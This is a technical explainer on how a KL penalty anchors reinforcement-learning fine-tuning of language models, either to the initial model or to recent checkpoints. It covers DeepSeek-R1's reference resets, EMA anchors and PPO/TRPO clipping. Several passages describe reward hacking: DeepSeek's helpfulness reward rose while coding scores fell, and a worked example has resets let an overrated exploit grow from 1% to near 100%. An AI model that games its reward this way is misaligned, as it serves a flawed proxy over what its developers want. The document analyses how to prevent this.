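# Anchoring fine-tuning to the initial model or to recent checkpoints

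## Two kinds of anchor: the starting model and a recent copy

Fine-tuning means training a model further after an earlier stage of training has finished. It can damage what the earlier stage produced, so developers usually keep the model close to a previous copy of itself, called the anchor. The anchor may be the initial model, as it was when the run began, or a more recent copy saved during the run. In a long run, the two copies can differ greatly.

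DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how much a model can change when its anchor is updated during training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made it from a pretrained language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty kept the model near a reference model, which the developers replaced every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the run lasted 10,400 steps, each an update on 512 responses to 32 questions. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

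At step 10, the penalty pulled towards DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was the reference model only for the first 400 steps. At step 1,000, it pulled towards the model of step 800. Step 10,000 is a multiple of 400, so the reference had just been replaced with a copy of the model in training, and the penalty was zero. DeepSeek kept updating the reference because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and the company wanted to balance exploration against stability. Other developers keep the initial model as the reference throughout. Anyone planning such a run has to decide which reference to use at each stage, and it need not always be the same one.

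### Policy, reward and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, π(y|x), which is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training samples responses from the policy and scores each one with a reward function r(x, y). DeepSeek-R1-Zero received rewards for correct results, such as a final answer that matched the known one or code that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

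Both are proxy rewards because they only approximate what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains proxy reward in ways that do not serve the developers' aim, or that harm it. DeepSeek saw this while training the later model DeepSeek-R1 with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek found that more steps with preference-based rewards might lead to hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

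Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward earns higher rewards even on new prompts, but the reward is a flawed measure of quality. Lambert's examples are long, confident, unhelpful answers and rare tokens repeated because the reward model scores them highly. An anchor is one defence, since a policy kept close to a sensible model should have fewer ways to exploit the reward.

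### KL divergence and its two directions

"Close" needs a number, and the usual one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q changes the result, and the divergences of successive updates do not add up to the divergence of the whole run.

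Suppose the initial model answers a prompt with A or B, each half the time, and after training the policy answers A 99% of the time. With the policy as the first argument, the KL divergence is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. With the initial model as the first argument, it is about 1.61 nats. If instead the initial model answers A 99% of the time and training brings the policy to an even split, the two values swap.

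Researchers call the version with the policy first the reverse KL, and the version with the anchor first the forward KL. Reverse KL is large when the policy takes up responses that the anchor almost never gives, but small when the policy abandons responses that the anchor often gives. In the first story, even if B disappeared altogether, the reverse KL would reach only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the forward KL would grow without limit. A reverse penalty is therefore better at keeping out strange new behaviour than at preserving old behaviour.

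Most penalties in language-model training nonetheless use the reverse direction, which is easy to estimate. The policy has already written the responses, so the training program only has to compare the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

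average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, and β, the penalty coefficient, is the amount of reward needed to offset one nat of divergence. Both averages are over the training prompts, so the objective does not penalize changes in how the policy handles other prompts, however large they are.

### The copies inside one run

Besides the reference model, training also involves an older copy of the model that wrote the responses. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, one for each update, so by the last update the model differed from the copy that wrote them. We can use these settings to calculate the age of each copy at three points in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run.

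| Copy | What it does | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The model in training | Step 10 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 |
| Sampling copy | Wrote the responses now in use | Step 0 | Step 992 | Step 10,000 |
| Snapshot | Limits how far this round of updates may go | Step 0 | Step 992 | Step 10,000 |
| Reference model | Appears in the KL penalty | Step 0 | Step 800 | Step 10,000 |

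A snapshot is a saved copy of the policy from an earlier step. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek's method simplifies, uses a snapshot to keep each round of updates small. Once a token's probability has moved a set proportion away from its value under the snapshot, PPO removes the incentive to move it further. Such a limit on one update or one round is a trust region, at least in the loose sense used in most of the literature.

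In DeepSeek's run, the sampling copy and the snapshot are the same version of the model, and many descriptions treat them as one thing. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) showed in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* that they serve separate purposes. The sampling copy is needed for a statistical correction, since responses drawn from one policy give biased estimates for another. The snapshot controls how fast the policy changes, and only its age matters for that. They trained PPO on 16 video-game environments and deliberately delayed the data so that each batch came from an outdated policy. Even a short delay hurt performance when one copy served both purposes. When they used the outdated copy only for the correction and a recent one to limit the update, performance held up until the data was about eight rounds old.

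In language-model training, these copies can differ even without a delay. Developers often generate responses with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and *EPRO* (2026) notes that the two can yield different policies from identical weights. *Rollout Correction*, part of the documentation for the widely used training library verl, says that many implementations ignore this difference and links the mistake to collapsed training runs. Reusing old responses causes another problem. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) points out that if each response pulls the policy towards the version that generated it, the policy has many different anchors at once and the updates become unstable.

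The reference model is chosen separately, and a recent snapshot cannot replace it. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) explains that clipping restrains the change from a recent policy, but after enough rounds the policy can still end up reward hacking, which the penalty against a reference model is meant to prevent. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, also assign the two copies different purposes and add that clipping puts no hard bound on cumulative movement, or even on a single step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 650 rounds of sampling, each with a new snapshot, so small moves in a consistent direction could add up to a large change.

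The terminology does not reliably distinguish the two anchors. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) calls the pretrained model its reference model and, a few lines later, uses "reference policy" for the copy that generated the samples. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, describes the clipping snapshot as both a "reference policy" and an "anchor". *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says PPO's constraints keep a model from straying destructively from its pretrained knowledge, but then attributes PPO's stability to a clipping formula that contains only the policy before the update. Symbols can be ambiguous too. One variant of PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty whose coefficient is also called β, but this penalty measures divergence from the snapshot, and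 in the forward direction. Phrases like "used a KL penalty" or "stayed within a trust region" don't identify which copy the policy was anchored to, so readers have to check the formula or the code.

### Anchors sorted by age

What most distinguishes one anchor from another is its age: how many steps lie between it and the current policy.

Some anchors stay fixed throughout the run. The usual choice is the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and before any reinforcement learning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a frozen model needs no training but must still process every response in full, which takes a lot of compute at scale.

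Some reference models are replaced at intervals, which is called a reference reset. DeepSeek's reference model was at most 400 steps old and about 200 on average. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes resets used for a different reason. As training went on, the KL term came to dominate the objective and the policy almost stopped improving. Periodically replacing the reference model with a recent snapshot of the policy, and resetting the optimiser's state at the same time, got the policy improving again.

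An anchor can also trail the policy continuously, as an exponential moving average (EMA) of its weights. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update theirs after every step by the rule

new average = η · old average + (1 − η) · current weights,

with η between 0 and 1. The contribution of older steps fades steadily, and the average age of the weights in the mix is 1/(1 − η) − 1 steps. At η = 0.995 that comes to 199 steps, close to the average age of DeepSeek's reference model, though without the sudden jump every 400 steps. The same rule covers the extremes. With η at 1 the average never leaves the initial model, and with η at 0 it is simply the policy of the step before.

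That last case uses the most recent possible anchor, updated at every step. PPO comes close to this by taking a new snapshot at the start of each round. These snapshots limit how fast the model changes but don't anchor it to the starting model.

### Where the two practices came from

Penalties for moving away from a pretrained model grew out of work on sequence models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques et al., 2017) trained a network on existing melodies and then rewarded it for following rules of music theory, with a KL penalty to preserve what it had learned from real music. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied such a penalty to GPT-2, with rewards learned from human comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) did the same for summaries, with a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. In each case the starting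 model had something worth keeping, and the developers did not fully trust the reward.

Trust regions came from reinforcement learning in games and simulated robotics, where Schulman and colleagues introduced Trust Region Policy Optimization in 2015 and PPO in 2017. Policies there typically started from random weights, so researchers had no reason to keep them close to their starting point. They worried instead that one oversized update could wreck a policy that had been improving. The usual argument is that experience collected by one policy is a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. Hilton and colleagues reject that argument and hold that the speed of the policy's change is what matters, whichever copy collected the data. RLHF adopted both practices, so a single run keeps a recent snapshot to limit each update and a reference model to stay near the start.

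### Drift, reward hacking and retention

Comparing anchors requires measures that are defined independently of the anchor. One is drift, the total distance between the policy and the initial model, usually given as a KL divergence in nats. The penalty term measures drift only if the reference model is the initial model. In a run like DeepSeek's, the logged penalty drops to zero at every reset while the drift remains, so measuring drift requires keeping the initial model and comparing the policy against it separately.

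Reward hacking shows up as a gap between the proxy reward and some measure that training did not use, as with the Codeforces scores that fell while the helpfulness reward rose. Drift is a poor substitute for such a measure because a policy also moves away from its initial model when it learns to solve hard mathematics problems, and we can't tell from the number of nats whether the policy improved.

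Retention is how much of the initial model's abilities and behaviour survives, and it needs separate tests on things the reward does not cover. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model gradually became less consistent at reasoning in one language during reinforcement learning. An extra reward for consistent language kept this behaviour stable but slightly lowered coding scores. An anchor is therefore only one way to improve retention, and a comparison between two anchors is informative only if the rewards were the same.

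## How far each anchor lets a model drift

A penalty for drifting from the initial model gives training a fixed end point, and extra steps cannot push the policy past it. Replacing the reference model with a recent checkpoint moves that end point further out. After enough replacements, the policy ends up almost where it would with no penalty.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt normally, for a reward of 0, or use an exploit that the reward function overrates, for a reward of 1. The initial model uses the exploit 1% of the time. The penalty coefficient β is 0.5, so each nat of divergence subtracts half a point from the objective.

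### The end point with a fixed reference

Call the initial model π₀. With π₀ as the reference, training maximizes the average reward minus β · KL(π‖π₀), and the best possible policy is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

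To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β · ln(π\*/π₀) + β · ln Z. Putting that in place of r turns the objective into

β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy scores as high. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They also note that with no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is a perfect measure of quality.

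In the example, the odds of the exploit start at 1 to 99, and the formula multiplies them by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. The probability rises from 1% to 6.9%, a drift of 0.077 nats, and stays there because any further increase would add more to the penalty than to the reward.

The effect of a given β depends heavily on how common the rewarded behaviour was in the initial model. For a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others, Dymetman calculates the β at which 90% of answers are correct. It is 0.23 if the initial model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. With a fixed reference and β = 0.5, rare exploits stay rare, and one that starts at one in a million reaches only about seven in a million. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was in the initial model. That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 but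 about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so rare behaviour can still become dominant under a fixed reference if β is small.

### Each reset applies the same reward again

Now train until the policy reaches its optimum, make that policy the new reference, and repeat. Call each cycle a round, and let π_k be the policy at the end of round k. The optimum of a single round, which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, write out for a penalty against the current policy, has the same form as before, with the latest reference in place of π₀. Leaving out the divisor Z and writing ∝ for "proportional to", we get

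π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

π_K ∝ π₀ · exp(K · r/β).

K rounds, each trained to convergence, have the same optimum as training against a fixed reference with coefficient β/K, since K/β = 1/(β/K). Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In Bayesian terms, each reset makes the last posterior the new prior, and the next round uses the same evidence again.

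For the exploit, every round multiplies the odds by another 7.39.

| Rounds | Exploit probability | KL from the previous reference (nats) | KL from the initial model (nats) | Fixed coefficient with the same optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 0.344 | 0.993 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.421 | 3.203 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 96.8% | 0.122 | 4.315 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.019 | 4.556 | 0.1 |

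An exploit that starts out rarer takes only a few more rounds to pass 50%, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of its initial rarity. The one-in-a-million exploit, which a fixed reference limited to seven in a million, passes 50% in the seventh round.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the choice of reference as a choice between two training targets. If the reference stays at the initial model, training optimizes for the best policy near that model. If each round's result becomes the next reference, the penalty limits only how far the model moves in each round, and training overall maximizes the reward as though there were no penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) bounds how fast this happens. After t exact rounds, the average reward falls short of its maximum by at most β/t times the divergence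 between the unpenalized optimum and the initial model. For the exploit, this divergence is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, so the bound after five rounds is 0.46, while the actual shortfall is 0.004.

In theory, resets preserve the initial model's relative probabilities for responses that earn the same reward. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that this holds for a fixed reference, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of two such responses by the same factor. Repeating the multiplication doesn't change their ratio. If ten correct proofs of a theorem earn equal rewards, the ideal policy still varies among them after any number of rounds, and loses only the responses with lower rewards.

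The reverse KL increases little when old behaviour disappears, so drift measured this way cannot exceed 4.61 nats here, however many rounds follow. Each round after the fifth still makes normal answers about 7.4 times rarer. The forward KL is 5.3 nats after five rounds and grows by almost 2 nats per round after that.

### Why the rounds' divergences do not add up

In the five rounds, the policy moved 0.077, 0.344, 0.421, 0.122 and 0.019 nats from each round's reference. These values sum to 0.98, but the final policy was 4.56 nats from the initial one.

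For any single response, the five rounds' changes in log-probability add up to ln(π₅/π₀). The rounds' KL divergences need not add up to the total drift, because each averages these changes over a different model's responses. The divergence logged in round 1 is an average over the responses of π₁, only 6.9% of which were exploits, while the total drift is an average over the responses of π₅, almost all of which are exploits. Round 1 raised the log-probability of the exploit by 1.94. That contributed little to the round's divergence because the exploit was still rare, but it accounts for 1.93 of the final 4.56 nats.

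We can calculate the gap exactly. Let μ_k be the average reward after round k, which in this example equals the exploit's probability. An identity in Dymetman for policies of this exponential form leads to

total drift − sum of the rounds' divergences = (1/β) · [(μ_K − μ₁) + (μ_K − μ₂) + … + (μ_K − μ_{K−1})].

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 2 · (0.926 + 0.640 + 0.193 + 0.028) = 3.57 nats, which equals the difference between 4.56 and 0.98 up to rounding. The gap is large when much of the reward remains to be gained after the early rounds.

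With the same numbers, resets allow a shift to the exploit that a fixed reference would prevent. Raising the exploit's probability from 1% to 99.6% increases average reward by 0.99. Measured against the initial model, the penalty for that shift would be 0.5 · 4.56, or 2.28, which is more than the gain. With resets, each penalty covers only the drift since the last reset, so the five penalties total only 0.49.

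For small changes there is a simpler way to see how steps combine. Zhang and Ba use the standard approximation

KL ≈ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ,

where Δ is the change in the model's weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the response probabilities react to a change in each direction. Divergence therefore grows with the square of the distance moved. If one step costs δ nats, K equal steps in the same direction cover K times the distance and cost about K²δ. If the steps point in random directions, the products between different steps cancel on average and the total is about Kδ.

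After 100 steps of 0.001 nats each, a model has drifted about 0.1 nats if the step directions are random and about 10 nats if they are all the same. The 10-nat figure is only a rough order of magnitude, because the approximation is inaccurate for drift that large. A trust region that limits each step to 0.001 nats would permit either outcome.

The square rule comes fairly close even for the large steps in the exploit example. The square roots of the five divergences add up to 2.0, and squaring that gives 4.0 nats, which is much closer to the true value of 4.56 than the plain sum of 0.98 is.

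### An averaged anchor slows the policy but does not stop it

An exponential moving average moves toward the policy at every step, so there are no separate rounds to count. Zhang and Ba instead analyse the gap between the policy's weights and the averaged weights. They assume the gap is small enough for the quadratic approximation and the reward gradient stays constant for a while. They can then analyse the gap along each eigenvector of F separately.

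The analysis uses six quantities:

- α is the learning rate, which scales every update.
- g is the gradient of the reward along the chosen direction.
- β is the penalty coefficient.
- λ is the value of F along that direction, so moving a distance s costs ½λs² nats.
- η is the share of the old average kept at each update.
- d is the lag, the distance from the average to the policy.

In one step the reward pushes the policy forward by αg, and the penalty pulls it back towards the average by αβλd. Meanwhile the average closes a fraction 1 − η of the lag. This gives

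policy's movement = αg − αβλd

new lag = (η − αβλ) · d + αg.

For settings that keep these dynamics stable, the lag settles at the value where the second equation returns the same d:

d = αg / (1 − η + αβλ).

Substituting it into the first equation gives the policy's steady speed,

αg · (1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ).

Without a penalty, the speed would be αg. The averaged anchor multiplies it by (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ), which is between 0 and 1 when η < 1. A fixed anchor corresponds to η = 1, so the speed falls to zero and the policy stops at a distance of g/(βλ) from the initial model, a drift of g²/(2β²λ) nats.

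We compare the anchors with αβλ = 0.005 and measure distance in units of αg, the length of one unpenalized step. The average uses η = 0.995 and the reset reference changes every 400 steps, so the two anchors have nearly the same average age.

| Steps | No penalty | Fixed anchor | Reset every 400 steps | EMA, η = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 82 |
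| 1,000 | 1,000 | 199 | 473 | 550 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 4,327 | 5,050 |

For the first hundred steps the choice of anchor hardly matters, because every anchor is still at or near the initial model. By step 1,000 the fixed anchor has nearly stopped the policy, while the others let it move at about half speed for as long as the reward favors further movement. After 10,000 steps the policy with the averaged anchor is 25 times as far from the initial model as the policy with the fixed anchor. By the square rule, its drift in nats would be more than 600 times as large, if the approximation held over such a distance.

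A slower average restrains the policy more. Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps, which is roughly 0.999 per step. With αβλ still at 0.005, this would cut the policy's speed to about a sixth. But it still limits only how fast the policy moves. Once the lag has settled, the divergence from the average is constant, so the logged penalty looks flat even though the policy is still moving away from the initial model.

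If the push from the reward, g, drops to zero, a fixed anchor pulls the policy all the way back to the initial model. With the moving average in the table, the policy and its anchor move toward each other until they meet, so the policy moves back 50 of its 5,050 units and stays there. Behaviour learned in an earlier phase of training can therefore persist after its reward is gone, unless something else removes it.

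### Penalizing both anchors at once

A developer who wants small updates and a fixed end point can use two penalties. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the share of β that applies to the initial model. Round k then maximizes

average reward − wβ · KL(π‖π₀) − (1 − w)β · KL(π‖π_{k−1}).

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses an update of this kind and gives its solution, which in the present notation is

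π_k ∝ π₀^w · π_{k−1}^(1−w) · exp(r/β).

The two anchors act like a single reference that lies between them, a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. Suppose that the previous policy had the form π₀ · exp(s · r/β), so that it had in effect counted the reward s times. The next policy then has the same form, with 1 + (1 − w) · s in place of s. Starting from zero, s becomes 1, then 2 − w, and approaches 1/w. The policy therefore approaches

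π₀ · exp(r/(wβ)),

the optimum for a fixed reference with coefficient wβ. The weight on the recent policy affects how the policy gets there but has no effect on the end point. Setting w to 1 gives an ordinary fixed reference. At w = 0 nothing ties the policy to the initial model, and s grows by 1 each round without limit, as it does with resets.

Adding a recent anchor does not raise the level at which drift settles, unless its weight is taken from the initial model's share. In the exploit example, with a weight of 0.5 on the initial model and an added weight of 2 on the latest policy, the exploit reaches 1.5% after one round, 3.7% after five and 5.7% after ten, and levels off at the same 6.9% as before. If a developer instead splits the original 0.5 into 0.1 on the initial model and 0.4 on the latest policy, the exploit reaches 89% after five rounds and levels off at 99.6%.

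The same pattern appears when the reward depends on an opponent. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) studies training as a game in which two policies compete to give the preferred response. It proves that, for small enough steps, each two-anchor update multiplies the divergence from the penalized game's equilibrium to the policy by at most 1 − w. With w = 0.2, each update removes at least a fifth of that divergence.

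*NashDreamer* (2026), on games with hidden information, describes a version called magnetic mirror descent, in which the long-term anchor is a "magnet" and PPO-style clipping replaces the penalty against the latest policy. Ordinary RLHF with PPO has roughly this structure, with the initial model as the magnet. If the magnet is fixed, its penalty shifts the equilibrium the method reaches, so an opponent can still exploit the resulting strategy to some degree. Moving the magnet might fix this, but *NashDreamer* reports no known convergence proof for a moving magnet or a fading penalty. The result for resets requires the reward to stay the same from round to round, and in a game against a changing opponent it does not.

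### Where real runs depart from the algebra

Few real runs reach the optima in these formulas. Nicolicioiu and colleagues say that developers rarely train models to convergence, and that this is partly why a policy tends to stay close to its starting point. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 26 periods of 400 steps, but the equivalence would give it an effective coefficient of β/26 only if the policy had converged in every period.

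In the linear model with αβλ at 0.005, a policy covers 87% of the way to its stopping point in the 400 steps before the reference changes. With a penalty a tenth as strong, it covers only 18%. The weaker penalty has little time to build up before each reset, so after 10,000 steps the policy has gone 91% as far as it would have with no penalty. Shorter rounds increase K but also reduce how far the policy moves in each one, so the drift can't be calculated from the number of resets alone.

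Very small coefficients also weaken the case for a fixed reference. Zhang and Ba use β = 0.001, which makes the factor exp(1/β) equal to exp(1,000), and they average the penalty over the tokens of a response, which weakens it further for long responses. At such settings, the length of the run and the size of the updates limit the drift long before the model reaches the optimum. Zhang and Ba also use the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight, so one cannot simply substitute their learning rate for α in the speed formula.

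Language models may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman tested this on three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, with a reward when the first and last tokens matched. The model conditioned only on the previous token, so it had no access to the first when choosing the last. At β = 0.5 it spread its probability over about 19 of the 27 sequences. At β = 0.1, the equivalent of five resets, it put 97% on a single sequence. The optimal policy would have put about 49% on six rewarded sequences to which the model gave almost no probability. Collapse also occurred at small β in a model that could represent the optimum, because gradient ascent did not find it. The guarantee that equally good responses keep their relative probabilities is therefore least reliable at the small effective β that many resets produce. With resets, an imperfect result also becomes the next reference,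 so later rounds build on its errors and the exact equivalence with β/K no longer holds.

Resets are far more dangerous when the reward model has a consistent bias than when its errors are random. If the rewards differ between rounds, the exponent contains their sum, (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)/β. Suppose two responses are equally good, and training runs for 25 rounds with β = 0.5. If independent errors shift the difference between their rewards by about 0.1 in each round, the errors partly cancel and typically change the odds by a factor of about 2.7. If the reward model scores the same response 0.1 too high in every round, the odds change by a factor of 148.

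Random error still causes some drift. In the linear model, if the gradient is pure noise, the fixed anchor limits drift to what about 100 unpenalized steps would produce, however long the run. With the moving average, drift keeps growing at about a quarter of the unpenalized rate, so 10,000 steps produce about as much drift as 2,500 unpenalized steps.

Two methods with the same optimum can still pass through different policies during training, whether or not they reach that optimum. Those policies generate different training responses, and the reward model may be more accurate on some responses than on others. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a fixed reference at the equivalent coefficient. The two methods earned similar proxy rewards, but resets scored clearly higher on the measure that stood in for true quality.

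## Keeping each update small: PPO clipping, lagged snapshots and target networks

Each round of training needs its own limit on how far the policy can move, whichever reference model a developer chooses, because the data for a round describe the policy that produced them. The updates rely on advantages, which estimate how much better a choice turned out than the policy's average in the same situation.

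An advantage can go out of date within a round. Suppose a policy sometimes starts a proof with induction but usually gets the last step wrong, so the opening gets a negative advantage. If an early update trains the policy to finish such proofs, induction becomes a good opening, but its advantage in the old batch is still negative. The batch becomes a worse guide to which changes would help as the policy moves further from the one that generated it.

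### TRPO's limit on each update

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how quickly old data lose their value. They start from a surrogate objective, L(π), which predicts the performance of a new policy π from data that the old policy collected. The surrogate ignores the fact that a new policy will end up in different situations. Close to the old policy this hardly matters, since L and the true performance have the same value and slope there. For larger changes they prove that

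true performance ≥ L(π) − C · max KL(π_old‖π), with C = 4γA/(1 − γ)².

The maximum is over all situations, A is the largest advantage in absolute value, and the discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. At π_old the right-hand side equals the current performance, so an algorithm that maximizes it in every round can never make the policy worse.

The guarantee is too cautious to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, C is 39,600, so a change of 0.01 nats subtracts 396 from the guaranteed performance, while the surrogate's predicted gain can't exceed 100. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximizes L while keeping the average KL divergence from the old policy at or below δ. All the robotics experiments used δ = 0.01, which is far too large a step for the theorem to guarantee improvement.

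Each TRPO update finds the direction that gains the most surrogate reward per unit of divergence, then searches along it for a step that satisfies the constraint. In simulated robotics, TRPO learned to hop and walk forward, while a version that replaced the constraint with a fixed-coefficient penalty learned neither, even with the best of several step sizes. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for language models trained on checkable answers and notes that it holds with the two policies in either order.

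### PPO's clipped ratio, step by step

TRPO's constraint requires expensive calculations for large networks. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced as a simpler substitute, works with ordinary gradient steps. For each token in the batch it computes the ratio

ρ = π(token) / π_snap(token),

where π_snap is the snapshot from the start of the round. The objective for that token, which training tries to increase, is

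min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

Here A is the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. A common setting is ε = 0.2.

Take a token to which the snapshot gave a probability of 0.10. With ε = 0.2, the clipping range runs from 0.08 to 0.12.

| Probability now | Ratio | Objective if A = +1 | Effect on the token | Objective if A = −1 | Effect on the token |
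|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pushes it up | −0.8 | None |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Pushes it up | −1.0 | Pushes it down |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Pushes it up | −1.1 | Pushes it down |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | None | −1.5 | Pushes it down |

If the token has a positive advantage, the objective rises with its probability until the probability reaches 0.12. Above that, the objective stays at 1.2, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient. The minimum in the formula matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. If the probability of a token with a negative advantage has risen to 0.15, clipping alone would remove the gradient that could lower it again, but taking the minimum keeps that gradient.

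In the first update of a round every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect until the policy has moved. Clipping therefore never restrains a run that makes only one update on each fresh batch. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 updates per round, so its ratios could move far enough to be clipped.

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping, KL penalties and no limit on updates across seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best KL penalty with an automatically adjusted coefficient averaged 0.74, and the best with a fixed coefficient averaged 0.72. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random.

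### Why clipping discourages large moves without bounding them

Once a token's probability ratio passes the clip limit, PPO stops pushing it outward but does not pull it back. The ratio can still move further out, because other tokens change the weights they share with it and an optimizer with momentum keeps moving in the direction of earlier gradients. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, although ε = 0.2 sets the upper limit at 1.2. In 25% to 45% of the samples they examined, depending on the task, the combined gradient met their condition for driving an already clipped ratio further out.

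Keeping the sampled token's ratio in range doesn't prevent large changes to the probabilities of other tokens. Suppose the snapshot gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. Training could leave the first at 0.5, drop the second to zero and raise the third to 0.5. The sampled token's ratio would still be 1, but KL(π_snap‖π), the divergence that TRPO constrains, would be infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are three or more choices. Their method reverses the gradient when the policy has moved too far, as measured by the KL divergence rather than the ratio. This improved performance on their tasks.

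Clipping does better by a different measure, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that this distance is bounded if the ratios of all tokens stay in range. If every ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the distance is at most 0.1. But PPO doesn't force every ratio to stay in range. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also says that the clipped objective doesn't define a formal trust region, but notes that it fits a broader theory that guarantees improvement if each round solves its optimization problem exactly.

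The clip also treats common and rare tokens unequally. A token with probability 0.5 can rise by 0.1 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further, but a token with probability 0.001 can rise by only 0.0002. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) argues that this can keep a policy stuck on a mediocre action when the better action starts out rare, because the common action can gain more probability in each round.

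### Separating the copy that collects data from the copy that limits updates

Hilton and colleagues, whose experiments with delayed data showed that the sampling copy and the snapshot can be different versions, rewrote PPO's clipped objective so that each has its own place:

(π_snap / π_samp) · min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with ρ = π/π_snap.

The first factor corrects for the sampling copy, π_samp, having generated the data. The ratio inside the clip compares the policy only with the snapshot.

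Suppose an old sampling copy gave a token a probability of 0.10, the policy has since raised it to 0.15, and the token's advantage is +1. If clipping also uses the sampling copy as its reference, the ratio is already 1.5 and the token contributes no gradient. With a fresh snapshot at 0.15, the ratio starts at 1, the correction factor is 1.5, and the token's probability can rise to 0.18 before clipping removes the gradient.

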